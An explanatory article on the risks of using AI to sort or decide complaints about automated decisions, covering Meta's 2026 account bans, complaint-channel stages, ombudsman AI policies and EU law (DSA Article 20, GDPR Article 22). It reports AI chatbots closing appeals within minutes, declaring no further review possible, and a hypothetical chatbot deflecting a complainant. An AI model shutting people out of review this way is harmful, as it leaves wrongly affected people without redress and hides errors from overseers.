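# Risks of using AI to filter complaints about AI decisions

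## How AI comes to judge complaints about AI decisions

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, wholly or mainly on its own, such as an account ban, a stopped benefit or a refused insurance claim. A complaint is any objection to such a decision, even if the organisation calls it an appeal, dispute or request for review. Organisations that decide about millions of people also receive complaints in bulk, and some use a complaint filter, which is software that labels, ranks, answers, closes or forwards complaints before staff who could change the outcome see them. When the original decision was also automated, one program's errors may be discovered only if another program lets the complaint through.

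The use of AI to judge complaints about AI decisions became a public controversy in 2026, when Facebook and Instagram users said they had lost their accounts to automated bans and then lost their appeals without, as far as they could tell, any human review.

### Meta's account bans in 2026

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take on more of its rule enforcement and user support. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the company would soon cut back on the outside vendors whose moderators review posts by hand. For user support, Meta (2026) described an AI assistant for account problems that typically responds in under five seconds, resets passwords, and makes it easier for users to see why Meta took their content down, how they can appeal and what happens next. Meta also promised that people would "continue to play a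 key role" in the riskiest and most critical decisions, and its first example was appeals of account disablement.

Language models now handle roughly half of the moderation requests that once went to people at Meta, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The company plans to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content.

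On 21 July the New York Times published the stories of several users who had lost their Meta accounts, which Constantin (2026) summarised the next day in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and Meta refused a week later: "You cannot request another review of this decision." According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, another summary of the Times story, Meta never told her which post was the problem. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. A petition calling on Meta to give reasons for its bans and put people in charge of reviewing appeals has more than 60,000 signatures.

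Similarly, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. According to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), she could reach only Meta's AI chatbots. When she requested a review, the chatbot told her that it had been unsuccessful and that her Facebook account was "permanently disabled". The only reason Meta gave was that the account "doesn't follow our rules". *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an anonymous blog post that relays details from Ault's interview with the Canadian public broadcaster CBC News, reports that her case was closed within minutes of her pressing the appeal button, with no second appeal allowed. She also paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises help from human agents, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had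 "reached her limit of support interactions". Ault is the only source for the timing, and nobody outside Meta has established why the company disabled her accounts.

Meta rejects the conclusion that users draw from such cases. Constantin reports that Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new tools make fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times raised. If so, the five bans are not evidence against the language models Meta is now introducing. But Roberts's reply addressed the bans, not who or what rejected the appeals, where Meta had promised people a key role.

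There is little public evidence on that point. Constantin writes that Meta said in March it would let AI handle appeals as well, but the company's announcement contains no such statement. The announcement gives staff a key role, which could mean that they read every appeal or that they write the rules by which a program rejects most of them. According to the headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, Meta's AI closed Ault's case. Ault received an answer within minutes, which suggests that software made the decision, but could not see how it was made. Hanson waited a week, which is equally consistent with a decision by a person or a program.

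Users tend strongly to believe that their appeals are handled automatically. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, received more than 750 eligible public comments on its first case about a disabled account. Its *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) records that many commenters thought the decisions were automatic, even on appeal. One commenter wrote that the appeal "feels like a second automated step", but conceded that other users' reports were impossible to verify. The commenters had grievances and were judging the process from outside, and a human reviewer might not have satisfied them. In a BBC report of August 2025, quoted on Slashdot, a user spent a month appealing, and the BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked the case and still found a breach.

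### The stages of a complaint channel

Complaint channels differ in detail, but a general model has six stages: intake, matching to a case, labelling by topic, scoring, automatic reply or closure, and forwarding to staff. In an invented example, a benefits agency's software stops a tenant's housing payment because her recorded income doubled in one month. The record is misleading because her employer entered two months' wages on the same date.

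To complain, the tenant has to know that the agency made a decision and that she can contest it. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The process they pieced together starts with that knowledge, some explanation of the decision and a clear path to a review. A tenant who never gets the letter about the decision won't complain, so the agency's complaint statistics will not include her.

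Intake is the form, phone menu or chatbot that receives the complaint. It can fail before any record of the complaint exists. The form may sit behind a login that a ban has disabled, or the menu may have no option that fits the complaint. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West. Many of the 230 who tried to appeal had difficulty, and platforms often gave them no instructions for starting. Some Brazilian journalists reached a chatbot but could not get past it. An AI system at Meta suspended the page of a small newspaper, Gazeta de Vargem Grande, over three job adverts. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* then collected complaints from reporters and local outlets about endless chatbot loops with no way to reach a person who could help.

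The software then matches the complaint to a decision, using a claim number, an account name or an email address. If someone mistypes the number, the software can't match the complaint and may close it as unidentifiable. Complaints about hacked accounts are harder to match, because the intruder may have changed the details the owner would use to prove the account is hers.

Matching also determines what a later reader can check. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that a proper examination needs the inputs the system received and the state of the world when it decided. If the system learns from new data, the examiner also needs the version that made the decision. If the benefits agency kept only a monthly income total, a conscientious official could read all of the tenant's complaint and still see nothing wrong with the decision.

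Labelling assigns each complaint a topic. If a tenant writes that she can't pay her rent and that the system has her wages wrong, a classifier could reasonably label her complaint a disputed decision, a change of circumstances or a payment enquiry. Each label leads to a different queue, and some lead only to a standard letter.

Next, the program scores each complaint for urgency, merit or both. Urgency is how much harm a delay would do, and merit is how likely it is that the original decision was wrong. One can be high when the other is low. For example, someone days from eviction may have a weak case. A program that scores merit has begun to judge the complaint, using only what the person managed to write and what the first system recorded. Someone at the organisation also has to choose the score below which a complaint gets no further attention.

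At the fifth stage, the software may send a standard explanation and close the file unless the person replies within, say, fourteen days. It may also close the complaint as a duplicate or as filed too late, or reject it on the merits. The complaint may be closed at this stage without anyone having read it.

The remaining complaints go to staff, but that doesn't mean anyone reads them. The queue may be longer than staff can clear, or the person handling a complaint may lack the power to reverse the decision. The team may no longer exist. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) relays the words of several unnamed employees, one of whom said they had several times recently gone to raise an issue with a particular moderation team and found the whole team gone. This account is second-hand and concerns an employee's queries, so it is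 weak evidence about users' appeals, but a complaint sent to such a team would go unread.

All of this is internal review, in which the organisation reconsiders its own decision. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied contrasted it with external review by a separate body, such as a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman. An ombudsman is an independent office that examines complaints about public bodies or companies, usually free of charge. External review has limits too. The Oversight Board says that it has received innumerable complaints from people locked out of their Meta accounts, but that its current rules don't allow it to take them as appeals. It could consider its 2026 case only because Meta referred it.

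### Ordering, closing and ruling

People who say that AI "handles" complaints may have any of three tools in mind, and the risks are very different.

A tool that ranks complaints affects how long each one waits. Staff still read every complaint if they have time to reach the end of the queue. But if 1,000 complaints arrive each week and staff can read only 600, the 400 with the lowest scores go unread for as long as the shortage lasts, which has much the same effect as closing them.

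A tool that closes cases may reject a complaint for reasons unrelated to whether the original decision was right, such as lateness, repetition of an earlier complaint or a missing document. A tool that rules on appeals does judge whether the original decision was right, and the organisation issues that ruling as its own.

An outsider may be unable to tell a closure from a ruling. The chatbot that gave Ault her result may have ruled on her appeal, closed it on a formal ground, or passed on a result from a person or another program. Meta describes its assistant as a tool that shows appeal options and tracks progress, which best fits the last possibility but leaves the source of the result unknown.

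### Three ways for a complaint to fail

Misclassification means giving a complaint the wrong label or priority, so that the organisation closes it, delays it or sends it to the wrong place. Because the tenant's message mentions wages, the software files it as a change of circumstances, and a clerk updates her income without looking at the stopped payment.

In quiet deflection, an organisation never decides a complaint because the person gives up, goes elsewhere or comes to think the matter is closed. For example, a tenant asks an agency's chatbot why her payment stopped. The chatbot correctly summarises the income rules and adds "Glad we could help", and she takes this for the final answer.

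Selective escalation means passing only some complaints to people with authority, and choosing them for reasons other than merit or urgency. Suppose the same payroll error affects two tenants. One copies her member of parliament into her complaint, the software flags the politician's name, and a manager restores her payment that afternoon. The other tenant's complaint stays in the ordinary queue.

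Better software helps with some of these problems more than others. A more accurate classifier would reduce misclassification, but deflection can happen even when every label is correct, as in the chatbot example, where each sentence of the reply was true. Greater accuracy also would not have helped with the program that flagged the politician's name, because that program did what its designers wanted.

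### Complaints as error reports

A wrongful ban harms the person banned, and the fault that caused it may be harming others. Aler Tubella and colleagues describe appeal as the democratic mechanism for correcting errors and making reparation. In one of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed, a group at Monash University argued that without a way to contest decisions, failing AIs "can go undetected for long periods of time".

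The reason is that some mistakes are easier to see than others. When a moderation system wrongly leaves a threatening post up, other users see it and report it. But a ban on an innocent user looks the same in the operator's records as a correct one, and often only the banned user knows it was a mistake. Re-checking a random sample of decisions catches some errors, but a checker who has only the information the program had will tend to reach the same decision. Rodney's case is the clearest example. When an intruder posts forbidden material, the records contain forbidden material from that account, and the owner has to explain that someone else posted it.

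Complaints can also expose faults when they are read together. When one program makes all the decisions, one fault produces many similar complaints at about the same time, and a reader who sees forty of them can suspect a cause that no single case would reveal. SmarterArticles cites Meta's disclosure that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the company blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, on the No Kings coalition and on a Florida Senate candidate. A filter that answers each complaint separately can hide the pattern, even if every answer is polite and prompt.

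Sometimes complaints prompt an inquiry into the whole system. Aler Tubella and colleagues recount how consumers complained when Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30 percent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, investigated and cleared the airline, but it also examined how the algorithm had set the prices and rejected the idea that automation made any difference to the airline's responsibility.

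Filtering complaints can make a platform's error rate look lower than it is. Suppose a platform bans a million accounts and 1 percent of the bans, or 10,000, are wrong. Half of the wrongly banned people complain, the filter forwards one in ten of their complaints, and staff reverse all 500 of those bans. A manager who estimates the error rate from reversals would get 0.05 percent, a twentieth of the true rate. The estimate would be even lower if the filter forwarded fewer complaints.

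According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If fewer appeals reach human reviewers, later models will presumably have fewer fresh human corrections to train on.

Complaints are a limited form of oversight even when none are lost. People need time and confidence to object, and discrimination is hard to recognise from a single case. Several submissions discussed by Lyons and colleagues therefore recommended audits and continuous monitoring alongside appeals, and one, from KPMG's Future AI Forum, argued that victims shouldn't bear the whole burden of contesting decisions.

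People hold three main views on using AI to filter complaints. Some think large organisations receive too many complaints to sort without AI, and that AI sorting can be fair if they design and test it properly. Others think every complaint must reach a person who has the facts, time and authority to change the decision. A third group thinks the organisation's incentives matter more than the technology, because an organisation that gains from leaving complaints unanswered will find ways to do so with or without AI.

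## The case for letting AI sort complaints

The defenders of AI sorting are mostly those who receive complaints, such as ombudsman offices, councils, contact-centre managers and platforms. They mainly argue that staff can't keep up, partly because the public has started using AI to complain.

### Longer complaints, and more of them

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), reported that AI appeared to have written or heavily assisted up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments in a small sample of cases. Some of these replies were helpful, but others misquoted regulations or cited laws and past decisions that don't exist, and caseworkers had to check them. In the most extreme cases, claims companies and lawyers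 sent more than 200 pages in response to a six-page provisional decision. In a submission to the financial regulator, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) said that heavy use of AI had made some people's positions more entrenched, so more cases went to an ombudsman for a final decision.

South Africa's National Financial Ombud has the same problem. According to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, its head, Reana Steyn, told a conference in March 2026 that complaints which once took a paragraph or two now run to 150 or even 200 pages, often with fake case law. Staff used to decide from the paragraph whether to investigate. The firms now use AI to write their replies too. Between March and December 2024, the office received nearly 36,000 complaints and resolved 28,000, taking 115 days on average for each case.

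British councils report similar problems. Сизов (2026), in *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*, translates a Guardian report of 8 November 2026 in which Deborah Evans, who heads an association of 5,600 council lawyers, said the average complaint used to be about two pages long. She said most are now ten times longer, and the worst she knew of was about 200 pages. A senior caseworker in a Labour MP's office said half the emails it receives involve AI in some form. *AI complaints 'overwhelming'* (Bevins) reports that Dorset Council received 2,400 complaints in 2025/26, up from fewer than 800 five years earlier, and that entering them into the council's system occupies one officer full-time. One councillor summarised what officers were telling him: "we can't put things right because we are too busy dealing with complaints".

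It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. But the paper included only surges that an official or a reputable outside source had already blamed on AI, and it makes no causal claim. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but he calls the evidence for AI's part in it "circumstantial and anecdotal".

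According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts year ended 31 March 2026* (2026), new cases fell by 30 percent, from 305,918 to 214,872. The entire fall was in cases from claims companies and other professional representatives, whom the service began to charge in April 2025. Cases from everyone else rose by about 7 percent, from roughly 153,000 to 164,000. The service ended the year with 157,990 cases waiting. It couldn't have progressed 92,956 of them with or without a sorting program, mostly because of unresolved legal and regulatory questions about motor finance.

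The evidence that complaints have become longer and slower to handle is better than the evidence that AI has increased their number. Most of these complaints are about matters such as bin collections, parking fines and loans, and people made many of the decisions behind them. Large platforms receive far more appeals, and would struggle with the volume even if every user wrote theirs without AI.

### Who waits when nobody sorts

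An organisation that refuses to sort complaints is still choosing who waits. Suppose an office receives 100 complaints a day, can read 100 a day and has a backlog of 3,000. If staff read them in order of arrival, everyone waits 30 working days, including both the person disputing a late fee and the person who will be evicted in a fortnight because their benefit was stopped.

Now suppose a program picks out ten complaints a day for staff to read immediately, but finds only eight of every ten urgent cases. Those eight wait a day at most. The other two stay in the ordinary queue, where staff now read 90 complaints a day and everyone waits about 33 working days instead of 30. The average wait for an urgent case falls from 30 working days to about seven.

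This is the best argument for AI sorting, because it holds even if the software is mediocre. But it depends on how the office runs the ordinary queue. In the example, staff still read that queue in order of arrival, so they reach every complaint eventually. If they always took the highest-scoring complaint first and fell behind, they might never read the lowest-scoring ones.

For a long time clerks picked out the urgent cases, as Steyn's staff did when they glanced at a paragraph and made a call. But if it takes two minutes to skim a two-page complaint, skimming 100 of them takes a little over three hours. At that pace, 100 twenty-page complaints take 33 hours, more than a full day's work for four people, before anyone starts investigating. Software can get through the same pages in minutes, and Britain's benefits department already uses a program to scan its incoming letters.

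The office can't save time by throwing out letters that look AI-written, either. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian report, notes that some letters cite foreign case law with no force in Britain, and that staff must still work out whether they contain a real grievance. They often do. In 2024 South Africa's ombud decided about half of its credit complaints in the consumer's favour, though only 12 percent of those about non-life insurance.

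### Fees, forms and other ways to cut the queue

Organisations that don't sort complaints can try to receive fewer. Some British bodies have set word limits or required fixed templates. Dorset's audit committee backed a plan to take complaints only through an online form, after the complaints manager promised exceptions for people who can't use one. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had introduced AI tools in 25 percent of the cases they studied, and fees or other barriers in 17 percent. Barriers are quick to introduce and do reduce complaints, but they deter poorer and less digitally literate people most.

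Supporters of AI sorting can present it as the way to keep complaint systems accessible. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic-technology charity mySociety, makes the related argument that public services have long rationed access through friction, because fewer people take part in a process that is slow or needs expertise. Now that AI removes this friction, an overloaded service may slow down or bring in new rationing without thinking about it. mySociety would prefer the service to choose its criteria openly, in line with its purpose, "rather than implicitly prioritising those with greater resources". The charity's examples include the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which gives priority to information-rights complaints of public benefit, and the British Academy, which draws lots among applications that score above a cutoff.

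Neither example needs AI, and some barriers are fairer than others. When the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives, consumers could still complain directly for free. Complaints about irresponsible lending fell from 71,682 to 24,975. The year before, representatives had brought the vast majority of them, and complainants had withdrawn or abandoned almost half. An organisation that says it must let software sort its complaints should first show that it has tried a measure like this.

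### Meta's accuracy figures

Supporters also argue that software makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. When the New York Times asked Meta about wrongful bans in July 2026, spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

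Software that sorts complaints should be compared with the review users would realistically get without it. Human moderators also make mistakes, and most users were never going to get a patient, fully informed reader.

But both figures are about moderation, the first decision on whether a post or account breaks the rules. In The Next Web's account, Roberts doesn't say how many decisions were tested, how the results varied by type of content, or how Meta established which decisions were mistakes. He also doesn't separate wrongful bans from missed violations, although a tool could improve on one and get worse on the other.

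A relative figure is also hard to interpret without the original error rate. Cutting mistakes by 13 percent prevents 1.3 mistakes per 100 decisions if staff get ten wrong, but only 0.13 if they get one wrong. And if the new tools make 15 percent more decisions than staff did, the total number of mistakes stays about the same.

Even a precise accuracy figure for first decisions wouldn't measure how well the same software handles appeals, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people banned. Take the platform from the earlier example, with a million bans, 10,000 of them wrong, and 5,000 wrongly banned people who complain. Suppose 20,000 rightly banned people also complain. A program that rejected all 25,000 complaints would be correct 80 percent of the time but would restore no accounts. Better measures are how many of the 5,000 wrongly banned people get their accounts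 back, and how many of the 20,000 rightly banned people do.

Appeals also involve different evidence. Athenia Rodney, whose accounts Meta removed after hackers had seized them, sent identity documents to the company. A human or automated reviewer then had to use those documents to work out who controlled the account on the day of the offending posts. Being able to recognise forbidden images doesn't help with that. Rodney also complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success until the Times intervened.

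An appeals program also has to deal with people who lie. The Next Web reports that hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. A program that gives accounts back too readily will give some of them to thieves, so Meta has a legitimate reason to be strict. Meta could show that its system is strict with the right people by having independent reviewers decide a sample of appeals again and publishing how often they disagreed with the system.

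### Help for people who find it hard to complain

AI could make complaint systems more accessible by helping people write their complaints. The NSW Ombudsman, which handles complaints about public bodies in New South Wales, Australia, funded a study with the University of Newcastle. A team led by Christine Armstrong built and experimentally tested a prototype portal that uses generative AI to help people write a clear, well-structured complaint, and lets them decide what to send. Many complainants seemed to benefit, especially people who speak English as a second language. The portal is a closed tool, so people don't have to put private details into a public chatbot, and its designers wrote the prompts to reduce the risk of the AI inventing facts.

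The Ombudsman's announcement calls the results significant and positive but gives no figures for the size of the gains. The study was also about writing complaints rather than sorting them. A better-written complaint is presumably easier for a person or a program to sort correctly, but this is an inference from the study, not a reported result.

Ombudsman offices disagree about how far to encourage people to use AI to write complaints. Ombudsman Western Australia's *Using AI to Write Complaints* asks people to use their own words if they can, because AI "can complicate and confuse things", and invites those who need help to call. The Financial Ombudsman Service also prefers consumers to describe their experience in their "authentic voice", but accepts that AI can help people who face language barriers or struggle to express themselves in writing.

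If AI lets more people complain, and some of them have good cases that they would once have kept to themselves, then part of the growth in complaints is a success. An organisation that responds with fees or a hard-to-use form will tend to lose these people again, while sorting at least keeps their complaints in the queue.

### Where ombudsman offices draw the line

Ombudsman offices have written rules for using AI on complaints, and these commonly let it help staff but not make decisions. According to its *AI Transparency Statement*, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, uses AI to write short summaries of complaints. The summaries help the office find the right team and "prioritise the most urgent complaints". AI also fills in complaint forms from letters and emails, and an officer must confirm each entry. The office never uses the summaries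 to decide what action to take, and staff may not send complainants AI-written text.

The Energy and Water Ombudsman of South Australia gives AI a smaller role in ordering complaints. Its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* does not list sorting by urgency as a use. Its online form uses AI to ask follow-up questions when a complaint is unclear. AI also comments on the information that utility companies supply when a case is closing, but "does not decide whether a case should close". It also helps staff look for recurring themes across complaint records. Supporters could emphasize this last use more, because a program can compare complaints handled by many different clerks.

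In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service has given all its staff an AI assistant, but Harris promises that "our decisions will remain human". For disputes in the car trade, the Motor Ombudsman's *Our Approach to AI and Technology* says AI organises information and picks out key details but "plays no role in determining outcomes". Commercial complaint teams use AI in much the same way, according to their trade body, CCMA. Its *AI is Having a Major Impact on Complaint Handling* says many British contact centres already use AI to categorise, summarise and route complaints, and CCMA tells them to keep human oversight "central to decision-making".

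These are organisations' descriptions of their own rules. They are good evidence of what careful offices consider acceptable, but they contain no error rates, so they can't show how often a summary leaves out a crucial fact.

### When sorting settles the case

The weak point in these rules is the word "decision", because AI can harm a complainant without making a decision about them. Suppose a tenant sends the Commonwealth Ombudsman 150 AI-written pages, and the date of her eviction is on page 140. If an AI summary leaves out the date, staff have no reason to treat her complaint as urgent. An officer will still read it, decide it and write to her personally, as the rules require, but by then she may have lost her home.

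In its *AI ethics and transparency policy*, the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) promises not to use AI to decide a complaint "that has passed through our triage stage". The promise doesn't cover complaints that fail triage, so it wouldn't prevent the office from letting software turn them away, though that doesn't mean the office does so.

The Financial Ombudsman Service has raised the same concern about the firms it oversees. Harris accepts that AI triage can resolve issues faster, but warns that inflexible software "might unintentionally filter out complex cases or miss signs of vulnerability". In its submission to the regulator, the service asked for guidance requiring firms to show that their automated triage actively identifies and supports vulnerable customers. It also wanted the guidance to say clearly that consumers can ask for human review where AI has influenced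 an outcome. The service has received very few complaints about firms' use of AI so far. That is only slightly reassuring, because a customer whose bank's software put her at the back of the queue would probably complain about the delay without knowing the software had caused it.

Supporters can reply that people also turn complaints away at intake. The Financial Ombudsman Service has consulted on a registration stage, so that only cases ready for investigation reach its case handlers, and on wider grounds for dismissing cases it considers unsuitable. A complainant is no better off being turned away by a tired clerk than by a program. On this view, an office should forbid closing any complaint that no person has read, which it can do while still using AI. The program may move complaints forward but not close them. Staff read the rest in order of arrival and check the original before relying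 on a summary.

Those conditions address most of the objection, but they also make the case for AI sorting much narrower. They allow the program in the queue example, which moved urgent cases forward and left everything else for staff to read, but not a program that rejects an appeal within minutes and tells the user that no further review is possible, however accurate its maker believes it to be.

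## The case for guaranteeing a human reader

People who hold the second view think every objection to an automated decision should reach a person who can change it. This goes further than forbidding software to close complaints. They argue that a person can hear facts the system never had, can depart from the rule, and is accountable for the result.

### What a person adds

Take the tenant whose housing payment stopped because her employer entered two months' wages on the same date. A program that checks her complaint against the income record will find the same doubled income and confirm the decision, but an official can phone the employer to check.

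This argument was stronger a few years ago, before language models could read the tenant's letter, compare it with her payslips and ask her for the one that's missing. She needs a review that considers new evidence, whether a person or a program carries it out.

The argument from discretion is stronger. Suppose the record is correct, and the tenant did earn too much in one month because she worked double shifts to pay for a funeral. The software has made no error, but an official might still decide that a family shouldn't lose its home over a month's overtime. Programmers can write exceptions only for situations they have thought of. The agency could let a language model make exceptions, but then nobody with public authority would have chosen to set the rule aside.

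Discretion also makes outcomes less predictable. In 2023 Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech as possible incitement 45 times. Two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions, and specialists had to decide. In its 2026 decision on a disabled account, the Oversight Board warned that reviewers with too much discretion may reach different results from the same information, while reviewers with too little may miss clear signs of harm.

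A human reader can be held accountable. A manager, an ombudsman or a judge can ask the official who signed a refusal to explain it, and a careless official risks a reprimand. But this works only if readers sign decisions in their own names, because a contractor who closes hundreds of appeals a day in the company's name is nearly as anonymous as a program.

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman review six reasons other scholars have given for including a person in an automated process: correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting dignity, assigning responsibility, helping users deal with the system, and preserving jobs. For social media, they accept correcting errors, giving reasons and helping users. They doubt that having a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post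 serves anyone's dignity, and they consider moderation jobs too unpleasant to preserve for their own sake. Their doubts about dignity have less force when an agency stops the payments someone lives on and a trained official could listen to her complaint.

### The Oversight Board's principles

The Oversight Board had an opportunity to call for a human reader in its decision of 4 June 2026. Meta had asked it to review the permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban. But most of the more than 750 public comments came from people who had lost their own accounts, and the Board added some principles for how platforms should handle such cases.

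The Oversight Board wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing, and to still see the platform's explanation of the ban while the appeal is open. It suggests letting them tag an appeal with an exception to the rules, such as satire or news reporting. It also says platforms should disclose what part automation played. Many commenters complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these accounts anecdotal, but concluded that an appeal isn't effective if a platform runs the decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". It wants platforms to use better AI to take account of what users write, and to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where someone can lose their account over a single violation.

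This falls well short of a human reader for every appeal. Someone or something also has to pick out the edge cases. On a large platform, a program would probably do this, and it would tend to choose cases where its confidence was low. Athenia Rodney's case might not be one of them, because software that checked only what was posted from her hacked account could have made the wrong decision with high confidence.

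The principles also don't bind Meta. The Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer in public. The Board expects to make some in later account cases. It also listed figures that platforms should publish, such as how many accounts they disable and under which rules. The list doesn't include how many people appeal, how many appeals are read by a person, or how many succeed.

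### Whether EU platform law requires a person

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, gives users in the EU the right to challenge such bans and any other moderation decision, from a hidden comment to a closed account. Platforms must handle complaints promptly and carefully, without discrimination or arbitrariness, and must overturn any decision that proves unjustified. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise rulings on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

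Griffin and Stallman argue that this does not require someone to look at each complaint, though many people would read it that way. A supervisor can oversee a process without handling every case. They also stress that Recital 58, in the law's preamble, requires complaint-handling systems, not individual complaints, to be "subject to human review where automated means are used". On their reading, a platform could let software decide most complaints while experts examine representative samples and use what they find to improve the software.

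Article 20(6) covers how platforms take decisions, but its wording leaves room for doubt. If software alone rejects a complaint, that decision rests solely on automated means, even if an expert later reviews a sample of other complaints. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the EU Court of Justice could well choose the stricter reading.

Griffin and Stallman also think having a person read every complaint would be impractical. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they expect overloaded moderators to approve more of the software's recommendations without checking them. The number of staff needed depends on how many people complain and how long a proper review takes. If users appealed 1 percent of those comment removals, there would be 11.6 million appeals. Reviewing them over three months would take about 400 full-time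 staff at one minute per appeal, or about 4,000 at ten minutes. For comparison, Facebook has 15,000 moderators, according to the article.

Far fewer people lose whole accounts, and Griffin and Stallman do want them to be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate properly with moderators. They allow narrow exceptions, such as spam and duplicate accounts. If the ban was wrong, the reviewer would also correct the training examples that had caused the software's mistake. Camille Hanson, who runs her business from Portugal, would have had someone to talk to under this proposal.

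Article 20(6)'s human requirement applies when software rejects a complaint or closes it as a duplicate, because the platform has then decided the complaint, though what the requirement means isn't yet settled. The article doesn't cover the order in which a platform handles complaints. If software only puts a complaint at the back of the queue, the user has to argue that the platform isn't being timely or diligent, or that its sorting is arbitrary. Those duties apply to sorting, but a platform can meet them without having a person do it.

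The European Commission has started to enforce the rules on appeals. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users explain their appeals or support them with evidence. A final decision against a platform could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, according to a summary by the law firm RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). The Commission's objection didn't address whether a person would read the appeals.

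### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to banks, insurers and public bodies as well as platforms. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

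Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, such as one on benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how far Article 22 extends. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her her score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, and it said that its clients made the actual decisions.

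The court set three conditions for Article 22(1) to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

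The court therefore held that the score was a decision in itself. Otherwise, it reasoned, organisations could get around Article 22 by treating a score as preparation for someone else's decision. OQ would also have faced a credit agency with no duty to explain its score and a bank that couldn't explain it. The court added that a law authorising automated decisions must also give people the right to human intervention, so public bodies can't escape this duty by relying on a statute.

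### Whether a "low priority" label is a decision

The same three conditions can apply to a complaint filter. Suppose the benefits agency's software reads the tenant's complaint and labels it low priority.

The label probably counts as a decision in the court's broad sense, and the software applies it without human help. The significant-effect condition is harder to judge because it depends on what staff do with the label.

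If staff read the ordinary queue in order of arrival, and the label means she waits 33 working days instead of 30, the effect probably isn't significant. It might be significant if she faces eviction in two weeks and a correct label would have got her an answer the next day.

Suppose the agency always takes the highest-scoring complaints first and never reaches the bottom 400 of each week's 1,000. Nobody then reads the low-scoring complaints, much as banks refused almost everyone with a low SCHUFA score, so there is a strong argument for treating the label as a decision. If the software closes low-priority complaints by itself, the tenant doesn't need the SCHUFA argument, because she can challenge the closure itself as an automated decision.

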